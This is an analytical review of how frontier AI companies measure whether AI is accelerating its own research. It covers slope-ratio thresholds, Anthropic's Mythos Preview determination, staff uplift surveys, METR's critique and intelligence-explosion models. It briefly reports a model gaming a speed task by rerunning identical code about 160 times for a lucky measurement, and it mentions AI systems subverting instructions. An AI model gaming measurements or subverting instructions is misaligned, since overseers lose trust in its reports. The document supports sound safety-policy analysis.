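Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's threshold, double the rate of progress for a year, and OpenAI's, five times the rate for "several months", both require 12 months of extra progress if "several months" means three. At double speed, a company makes 24 months of progress in 12. At five times the speed, it makes 15 months of progress in three. The comparison also assumes that both companies start from the same baseline. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

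| Rule | Progress at the old pace | Extra progress | Rise on an index that used to grow 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x for 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 30 points |
| 5x for 3 months | 15 months | 12 months | 19 points |
| 5x for 6 months | 30 months | 24 months | 38 points |

On the public index, 19 points is almost the entire gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two rules also give different results at other speeds. A company that moved at four times its old pace for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress without ever meeting OpenAI's condition.

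If automation speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress must more than double in speed for total progress to double. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold rise (9 × 9). Compute still contributes its usual threefold, so efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Algorithmic progress must therefore triple in speed. By the same arithmetic, it must become nine times as fast for total progress to reach OpenAI's 5x.

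### The Mythos Preview determination

In April 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold. It began with the slope ratio, which is the recent rate of growth of an index divided by its earlier rate. To estimate the two rates, Anthropic used the AECI, its internal version of the index, and took each Claude model's score at its best settings. It dropped models that did not set a new high, chose a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after it.

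Anthropic repeated the calculation with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher ratio depends almost entirely on the single step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Because those models are only two months apart, an error of one point in that step changes the annual rate by six points.

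Another problem with the index is that a new model might always seem to break the trend when few suitable tests exist for it. To check for this, Anthropic recalculated the index as of each past release, using only the data available then. It also removed groups of models and benchmarks. It concluded that progress had sped up, but that the size of the increase varied significantly with the data and method.

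Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out acceleration, reasoning that AI cannot be speeding up progress if progress has not sped up. Progress had sped up, so Anthropic had to explain why, and it gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

The most direct reason was that people had made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. This reason is also the hardest to check because the details are confidential, although Anthropic shared more of them with outside reviewers. Interviews work fairly well for tracing a distinct breakthrough but poorly for detecting small amounts of help spread across thousands of routine tasks.

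Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the slope could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. This is correct, but it also means that steady growth would not have ruled out Mythos Preview speeding up research, because its effect would appear only in later models.

The third reason was that a gain in productivity does not speed up progress by the same factor. In a survey, staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas at scale, and Anthropic estimated that the overall progress multiplier was below 2x. It said that reaching 2x would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If the rate of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity and a 40-fold uplift doubles it, a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3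 times as fast. The card does not give the estimates behind Anthropic's conversion from productivity to progress, so outsiders cannot check how much the result depends on them.

Finally, staff credited the model with several major research contributions in the first weeks. When Anthropic followed these up, each was real but smaller or different from what people had thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, because it had focused on positive claims and could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

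None of this tested what the new model could do for future research, which Anthropic judged mainly from its staff's daily experience. In a survey of 18 staff members, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its supporting software. Anthropic also described several of the model's failures. In one, the model was asked to make some code faster and ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance.

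An outside group gave an early version of the model a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. The model found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the same insights. But the problem was unusually suitable for AI because it was well defined and its results were easy to verify. The model still judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

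Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable on this evidence. But its range for the slope ratio included 2x, so the decision depended on explanations that only the company and a few reviewers could examine. A rate threshold was supposed to replace some of the judgement that direct tests require, but in its first real use it mostly shifted that judgement to deciding what had caused the change in slope.

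### After Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was close to the old trend. Anthropic's line through earlier models, up to Opus 4.6, rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about one point above that line, or less than a month ahead, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. This suggests the gain did not carry over to all of Anthropic's models. The comparison does not show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because nine days was too short for any speedup to affect the next release.

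Opus 4.7 also shows a flaw in the slope ratio. The calculation includes only models that set a new high, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so its score could not affect the ratio, however low it was. A company that uses the measure should also report how far each new model is from the trend, including models that do not set a record.

The public index gives a milder picture. In Epoch AI's later edition, Anthropic's best public score rose from 155.0 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June. That is about 22 points a year, or one and a half times the industry's recent trend. Both scores are uncertain, and if their errors are independent, the rate could be from about 11 to 33 points a year. The industry's best score has risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024. But an industry-wide trend can hide acceleration at one company, because a company that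 is catching up may improve very quickly without raising the industry's best score.

### A common threshold at 5x

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. They chose at least five times the trend for at least three months because it is more lenient than Anthropic's doubling and compatible with Google DeepMind's wording, so all three companies have in effect accepted it already. Their rule compares a company's newest frontier model with an earlier one:

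r = (C_new − C_old) ÷ (t_new − t_old)

Here C is a model's score on the index and t is its release date. The two models must be released at least three months apart, and the company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline rate.

One test of the rule used Mythos Preview, with scores read from Anthropic's chart. Opus 4.6 was only two months older, short of the three-month minimum, so the test compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5. The score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. Over the baseline period, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, above 2x but well below 5x. If each of the two recent scores were off by a point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.0, still between 2x and 5x. Using Opus 4.6 despite the three-month minimum raises the ratio to 3.29.

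Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the proposed threshold of 5x. That would have been a gain of 30 points in just over four months, nearly twice Anthropic's gain in the whole baseline year. The threshold is therefore useful as a limit that no company should exceed without acting, but it is much too high to give an early warning.

A ratio of 2.66 also does not mean that Anthropic had met its own condition, because the company counts a doubling as two years' progress in one year. On these figures, it had made about 12 months' progress in a little over four months, a gain of seven months. Two years' progress in one year would have been a gain of 12 months.

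Counting extra months of progress would be a better rule than using a multiple alone. A company could promise to act once it had gained 12 extra months of progress in any period of up to a year, and to investigate after six. This would catch a company that moves at four times its old pace for a year. It would also be less sensitive to errors when models come out close together. At the baseline rate, a one-point error always equals about three weeks of progress, but it has a much larger effect on a rate calculated over only two months.

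The measure would still detect acceleration late. Anterola and colleagues accept that it looks backward, and consider this a reason for every company to agree to it, since the true pace is probably even faster once the new model starts to help. The delay is a drawback for a safety trigger, because a company running at exactly 5x would have made 15 months of progress before it crossed the threshold, and the model that caused the acceleration would already be working on its successor. Anthropic's policy is better in this respect because it applies when the company observes "or expects" a doubling. This means it can apply in time, although an expectation is easier to dispute than a measurement.

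### The choice of baseline

The result depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. Mythos Preview would have crossed the 5x threshold if the baseline had been 8.7 points a year or less. Anterola and colleagues' baseline begins in March 2024, about when progress on the public index sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best public score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Scores on the two indices are not comparable, so an earlier baseline might not have changed the result, but a twofold difference in the baseline could easily do so.

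On the public index, double the earlier rate would be 16 points a year, and double the later rate would be 30. Growth is now ordinarily 14 or 15 points a year, so a trigger based on the earlier rate would stay close to its limit for years. It would give little information, because it would mainly reflect an acceleration that happened two years ago. This helps to justify Anthropic's decision to require a doubling of the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI help.

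The change also gives Anthropic more discretion, because it has to decide when AI help became significant. If that help grows gradually, a later cut-off date will probably give a higher baseline that includes some of the acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing the baseline period and the resulting rate before it scores another model.

Anterola and colleagues recommend a fixed baseline period, because a moving baseline can hide steady acceleration. If progress speeds up by 40% every year and a company always compares it with the year before, the ratio will always be 1.4, even though after three years the pace is 2.7 times what it was at the start.

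### Acceleration without automation

The acceleration of 2024 shows why the cause matters. Growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.9, so a threshold set at a doubling, whatever its cause, would nearly have been crossed. AI could not have been doing much of the research, because GPT-4, one of the best models before the change, had a time horizon of about four minutes. More likely, developers found a new way to improve models, since the first reasoning models appeared that year.

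Anthropic does not want its threshold to apply when a company speeds up only because it has more staff, more compute or better tools. Its concern is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause, because cyber, biological and other hazards arrive sooner.

Faster progress shortens the lead time before any hazard, so a company should bring its direct tests and safeguards forward even if people caused all the acceleration. In that case, it need not act as though AI had started to improve itself. A framework could therefore have one trigger based on speed alone for earlier tests and safeguards, and a second that also considers the cause for responses to AI self-improvement.

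Finding the cause of faster progress is difficult. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI-research benchmarks are also rising faster. This is weak evidence, because a better model will usually do better on those benchmarks whoever designed it. They also suggest examining changes in the inputs to research, which is more useful. If a company doubled its experimental compute just before progress sped up, compute is an obvious explanation. But companies rarely publish these figures, so even if outsiders could calculate the rate of progress from public scores, they would need access to the company to explain it.

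### Automation without acceleration

AI can also speed up research while the overall rate of progress stays the same. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, nine from growth in compute and six from human research. If a chip shortage cuts compute's contribution to four points and research done by AI adds five, the index still rises by 15. The slope ratio is 1 even though AI now accounts for a third of the progress.

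Anthropic's main use of the slope ratio fails in this case, because steady growth does not rule out a large contribution from AI. Its July revision dealt with the problem by changing the threshold so that it does not apply if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. The company argues that if AI gains have only been offsetting a slowdown from other causes, they may continue to do so, and there may be no reason to expect acceleration.

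That is a consistent way to define the hazard of fast progress, but it gives less warning. In the example, if the supply of chips recovered and compute again contributed nine points, growth would jump from 15 points a year to 20 without any improvement in AI research. The slowdown would have hidden the change until the company had less time to respond. Steady progress also does not mean that people still understand and control the research. The other half of Anthropic's threshold covers this danger only once AI can fully substitute for its research staff.

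A better measure would compare progress with the growth of the inputs that produced it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which sets out a theory of runaway progress and tests its conditions on recent data, uses such ratios. In the example, progress stays the same while compute grows more slowly, so progress per unit of input growth rises, which reveals AI's contribution. If progress and inputs sped up together, the ratio would stay the same and AI would be a less likely cause. Only the company has the figures to calculate the ratio, but it could give them to an auditor.

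The same paper separates two kinds of progress. Capability gains let AI do more kinds of research task, while efficiency gains let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. It argues that the slower of the two limits the overall pace. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do still limit progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

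A composite index mainly tracks improvements in capability, not reductions in the cost of running models. If a company made its models ten times cheaper to run, it could run ten times as many AI researchers for the same money without any change in their score. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that there is no clear way to combine the two kinds of progress in one number. A rate trigger based only on an index could miss an important part of a feedback loop, so a company should also track the cost of a fixed level of performance.

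### Whether acceleration would continue

Anthropic's July wording also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. For a company whose research is fully automated, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* expresses this condition in a simple formula:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of the company's AI software and c is a constant. In models of this type, λ describes how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly further progress becomes harder. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is greater than β, but growth slows if λ is smaller, even with no people involved. The rate can suddenly double in either case, so the slope ratio alone cannot show whether acceleration will continue.

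*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates a similar condition using the public index. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by more than about 15%. Even a fourfold productivity gain over the period examined, which is very likely an overestimate according to the paper, would imply only about 9% per point. This weakly supports Anthropic's view that a runaway loop had not begun. The paper has almost no evidence for the actual gain per point, because studies of research uplift do not report how much productivity changes as models become more capable.

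## Measured uplift to a developer's own research

Anthropic's figures for how much AI helps its own staff differ, but they could all be right because they measure different things. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll, the company's researchers estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold. In April, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI.

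### Five quantities that people confuse

| Quantity | What it measures | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | How much of the finished code comes from AI | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Speed on a task | How much less time a given task takes with AI | Two hours instead of two to three days for one repair |
| Output per researcher (research uplift) | How much more people produce with AI than without it | About 4x in March 2026 |
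| Share of research led by AI | How much of the work AI directs under human supervision | 26% in August 2026 |
| Progress multiplier | How much faster AI capabilities advance because of AI help | Below 2x in April 2026 |

The share of code written by AI exaggerates the gain in output because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If coding takes up 40% of the working week and AI writes 80% of the code, an engineer who spends no time checking it saves 32% of the week and works about 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Counting lines of code also measures quantity rather than quality, and Anthropic calls its own eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement".

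Large gains on single tasks don't add up to equally large gains in output. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes didn't save anyone four years. Anthropic avoided this problem in its March poll by asking 130 employees about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

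### From uplift to the progress multiplier

The simplest way to connect uplift and progress is to assume that the rate of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output:

progress multiplier = uplift^a

If the exponent a were 1, doubling everyone's output would double the rate of progress. Anthropic expects a much smaller effect, partly because research effort has diminishing returns. With a = 0.25, a fourfold uplift makes progress 4^0.25 = 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.25) = 16x. Anthropic thinks a doubling would take an uplift of about 40x, which implies an exponent of ln 2 ÷ ln 40 = 0.19.

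| Exponent a | Progress with 4x uplift | Uplift needed for 2x progress | Uplift needed for 5x progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3x | about 40x | about 5,000x |
| 0.25 | 1.4x | 16x | 625x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 4x | 25x |
| 0.75 | 2.8x | 2.5x | 8.6x |

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in a survey. With an exponent of 0.5, that would double the rate of progress, which is the company's threshold for automated research. This part of its case that Mythos Preview fell short of that threshold therefore depends as much on the exponent as on the survey.

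*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a way to estimate part of the exponent from a company's accounts. If the company divides its budget sensibly between researchers and computing, a 1% increase in either one raises total research effort by roughly 1% times that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. A fourfold uplift would then raise research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. If algorithms improve in proportion to effort and account for half of all progress, with growth in compute accounting for the rest, total progress becomes 1.3 times as fast.

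To double total progress on these assumptions, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which requires an uplift of 3^3 = 27x. That is fairly close to Anthropic's 40x, so the company's claim is plausible, but the result depends heavily on the share of research spending that goes to pay. If pay were half of spending, an uplift of 9x would be enough, and if it were a fifth, 243x would be needed.

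### The compute bottleneck

Researchers at AI companies spend much of their computing power on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If AI lets a researcher write experiments four times as fast but the chips can't run more of them, the extra experiments wait in a queue.

Suppose a project spends 60% of its time waiting for experiments and 40% on human work. Doing the human work four times as fast shortens the project to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of its former length, so it finishes 1.43 times as fast. The power rule with an exponent of 0.25 gives almost the same result. But at an uplift of 16x, the power rule gives 2x progress and the waiting model only 1.6x. The waiting model can't exceed 1.67x, no matter how fast the researchers work. The two models barely differ at the uplift Anthropic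 has reported, so data from today's companies can't show which will be right later.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether labour can replace compute. With more and better labour, a company might choose its experiments more carefully, or get the same information from smaller ones. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Better algorithms might then be worth little until the company had the chips to use them at full scale. An earlier attempt used relative prices to estimate how well labour substitutes for compute, but the result was inconclusive.

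The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a company randomly varied how much labour and compute its teams received. That would be expensive, so the paper suggests using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would be guesses, but a company could collect them in a week.

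The exponent may also be rising. AI systems that do research run on computing power, so a company that uses more of them is moving its spending from experiments and salaries towards AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders cannot tell whether coding now takes up a large part of the research compute budget or still a tiny one.

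Human review can be a bottleneck, as well as compute. Anthropic found that once AI was writing more code, human review of that code began to hold up the work. A company could speed up progress by reviewing the code less carefully.

### Trials and surveys

In METR's 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

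The slowdown is out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025. Their misjudgement of it matters more here, since most figures for research uplift come from people's own estimates. The tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, but the developers thought they had taken 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their reported fourfold uplift would be about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the error carries over to other people and better tools, but Anthropic also expects the true figure was somewhat lower than the poll suggested.

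In METR's follow-up, many developers did not want to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks on which they expected it to help most. The remaining tasks probably understated the benefit. METR concluded in 2026 that developers were likely getting more from AI than a year earlier, but that its data were too weak to tell how much more. It then changed the study's design. This selection problem will get worse as AI becomes more useful, because a trial needs developers willing to work without it.

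Comparing a new model with an older one, rather than with no AI, would partly avoid this problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability. Such a trial would also show how much research uplift grows with each point on a capability index, which is the number most needed to set a trigger.

Surveys currently cover far more people than trials do. In a METR survey conducted between February and April 2026, 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers reported productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x, well below Anthropic's 4x from about the same time. Part of the gap is probably real, because Anthropic's researchers had early access to Mythos Preview and know how to use their own models.

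In February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If uplift grew from 1x then to 4x by March 2026, it doubled about every six and a half months. At that rate, the difference between 1.4x and 4x is one and a half doublings, or about ten months of growth. A trigger based on surveys could therefore go off about ten months earlier or later depending on whom the company asked and how it worded the question.

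### METR's review of a staff survey

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Claude model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests for this ability, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic had conducted the survey.

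The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". That answer covered a 1% chance as well as a 49% chance, so even if every respondent had chosen it, their answers would not have established that the risk was very low.

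Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR, which saw only summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard. But some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, and because Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers, it could correct errors in only one direction.

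The report then stated that none of the five participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR's original review counted this as a significant issue. The updated version omits it because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) recommends the original because it describes the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

METR also objected to the survey's wording. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either offering a very low answer option, such as under 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

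METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out dramatic acceleration. AI could speed up progress enormously by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results, even if people still chose every research direction. Anthropic considers this unlikely by default. It expects dramatic acceleration to require either AI that could replace many senior researchers or extreme specialised abilities that its staff would readily notice. METR's objection is the more cautious basis for a trigger, because a trigger that applies only once AI can replace researchers could miss most of the acceleration.

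METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Neither kind of evidence is available for a new model that only its developer has used. METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on various research inputs.

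In the later survey of 18 staff about Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not follow up with people who gave high answers, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. Publishing the original answers is an improvement, but 18 people is a very small sample.

### Research led by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This measures who directs the work, which productivity surveys leave out. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the share would be too high if they overestimated AI's contribution.

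Even an accurate share is hard to convert into uplift. Suppose a company's staff keep running their 100 projects while Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have started. Claude's share is 35 ÷ 135, or 26%. The company's output has risen by 35% if the new projects are as valuable as the old ones, but it has barely changed if they are mostly minor cleanup. Claude would also have a 26% share if it had taken over 26 of the original 100 projects, with no increase in the total. The share is therefore better evidence of how much control people have handed over than of how fast research is moving.

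OpenAI also claimed in September to have built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate, and OpenAI reports that its agents succeed 35% of the time on tasks of only four to eight hours. The company promises to slow or stop development if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but this kind of milestone doesn't determine when the risk becomes unacceptable.

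Anthropic has also tried to measure progress at choosing what to work on, which is harder to automate than doing the work. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

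The person had chosen badly in all of these moments. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the 64% among the best evidence for acceleration without mentioning how Anthropic selected the cases. The rise between models is informative because they all faced the same moments, but the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

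### Whether uplift feeds on itself

Research uplift can rise before progress accelerates, which gives it a clear advantage over the slope of a capability index. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity, and allows for part of the gain to be lost. A company has to evaluate, train and deploy a new system before the system can help with the next one. Uplift measured during that delay could warn of an acceleration that no index yet shows.

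The threshold of 15% per index point, mentioned earlier, comes from a similar loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires a roughly 15% improvement in algorithmic efficiency. It also assumes, based on past data, that algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow at the same rate, so each point gained has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

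The paper's estimate of 9% per point spreads a fourfold uplift evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. But the calculation treats a gain in researchers' output as an equal gain in research effort. If labour is only a third of the effort, the average falls to about 3% per point, and the figure for the last eight points falls to about 6%. A self-sustaining loop had probably not begun by mid-2026. The paper stresses that the return to capability appears to be rising, and does not rule out such a loop in the near future.

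A loop might also speed up only part of AI research. AI is most useful where a program can quickly check the answer, such as when making training code run faster. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the average speedup that Claude models achieved on one such task rose from about 3x to 52x. These gains are limited, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A company could therefore measure a large uplift for a year and then see progress slow as the easy gains ran out.

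### Proposed metrics and who could check them

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics to cover what benchmarks leave out. Some track how far automation has gone, such as how researchers spend their time and how research spending is split between people and computing. Others track whether people still understand and control the work, such as how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions and how many errors reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues think the metrics work best together. If AI made more of the important decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work, that would be worrying even if progress had not sped up.

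They also recommend measuring uplift separately for safety research. If AI makes capabilities researchers four times as productive but safety researchers only twice as productive, safeguards will fall further behind capabilities. A company could compare the two with little extra work by reporting its staff survey results by team, though the answers would have the same weaknesses as other self-reports.

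Outsiders can already estimate some of the metrics. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent researchers start with the number of research staff and the uses of computing power, for which public sources exist. These estimates are rough, and total headcount does not distinguish researchers from other employees. Independent groups could also write the surveys, so that every company asked the same questions, and build software to track researchers' time. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report sensitive information confidentially to governments, such as how they divide their spending or cases where an AI system subverted its instructions. Governments might then publish only totals for the industry.

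Spending data is probably the most useful addition to trials and surveys. METR asked for it in its review, Chan and colleagues recommend tracking it, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* needs it to calculate how uplift affects progress. A company must keep financial records anyway, so an auditor could check the figures without judging the quality of any research. The important number is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers rather than experiments, and that paper found no public data on it. The share would show how much a company uses AI but not how much the AI contributes, so it couldn't replace trials and surveys.

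Toner and colleagues are less hopeful that better data would end the argument. Some participants in their workshop expected rapid progress towards very high degrees of automation, and others expected a plateau much earlier. Because the two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, each could fit the same new data into its own view. A company can limit this problem if, before measuring anything, it writes down its exponent, its survey questions and the result that would make it act. It could still revise the exponent later, but outsiders would see the change.

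Someone outside the company also has to be free to publish what they find. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could publish its review only with the company's consent. Anthropic redacted nothing, but METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block the whole review. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review for the August 2026 risk report but had not used it.

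## How closely hazard benchmarks follow general capability

A company that uses a general measure to screen models, or to schedule or replace direct tests, assumes that hazardous skills rise with general capability. The argument for this assumption is mostly statistical. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number per model, known as the general factor, describes most of the differences between their scores. If hazard benchmarks, which test dangerous knowledge or skills, follow the same pattern, a general score should predict how models do on them.

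### The general factor

Researchers usually look for this factor with principal component analysis. They make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescale the columns so that every benchmark has the same spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining differences and is uncorrelated with the first.

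Suppose there are n benchmarks and each pair has the same correlation r. The first component's share of all the variation is then

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With 12 unrelated benchmarks, the share is only 8%. With 12 benchmarks that correlate at 0.79, it is 81%.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned. The first principal component of their scores on standard benchmarks explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. The paper closely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability mattered most for that prediction, so a general score alone would have missed something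 relevant to hacking.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks that developers presented as measures of safety were measuring capability instead. They scored the general capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which explained 70.8% of the variation. They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on other tests, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help an attacker.

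Scores on the hazard benchmarks correlated with general capability at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count more hazardous knowledge as less safety. A typical ordinary benchmark in their set correlated with the first component, their measure of general capability, at about √0.708 = 0.84, so the hazard benchmarks tracked general capability about as closely as ordinary ones did. Training compute predicted the hazard scores about as well, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.91.

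Such a correlation doesn't mean that a capable model must have hazardous knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes "unlearning", training meant to remove selected knowledge, and reports that one such method lowered a model's WMDP score while largely preserving its general ability. The correlation in Ren and colleagues' data describes how developers trained models at the time, and it could weaken if many of them adopted unlearning.

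### A second dimension

The first component explains less of the variation in newer benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, its share is only about half for the scores behind the public index. The analysis uses benchmarks created since 2023, which are more varied than the older ones, and fills in many missing scores with estimates from similar models. Either choice could have affected that share.

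The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but models that scored high on it tended to be good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, and relatively weak at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, which explains the title. Two models with the same general score can therefore have different strengths, and a model that is unusually good at long computer tasks might also be unusually good at hacking.

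Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and require separate work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Existing scores would look similar in both worlds. The difference matters for hazards because there is no market for help with recovering a virus. In a contingent world, that skill would improve only as a side effect of legitimate biology training, while hacking skill would benefit from the heavy investment in coding.

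*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component explained 79.4% of the variation. Zhu found that four benchmarks of paid work and agent tasks did not form a separate factor. Three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than one factor did, but the improvement was only about 4% of the benchmark's variance, and it reversed with a different type of prediction method. A general score loses some information about particular skills, even when standard tests find only one factor.

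Few studies relate general scores to current hazard benchmarks. Epoch AI built a cyber version of its general capability index by adding 34 cyber benchmarks. It scales the cyber version to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the cyber version can show a sudden jump by one model, but not whether cyber skill has been growing faster than general capability for years.

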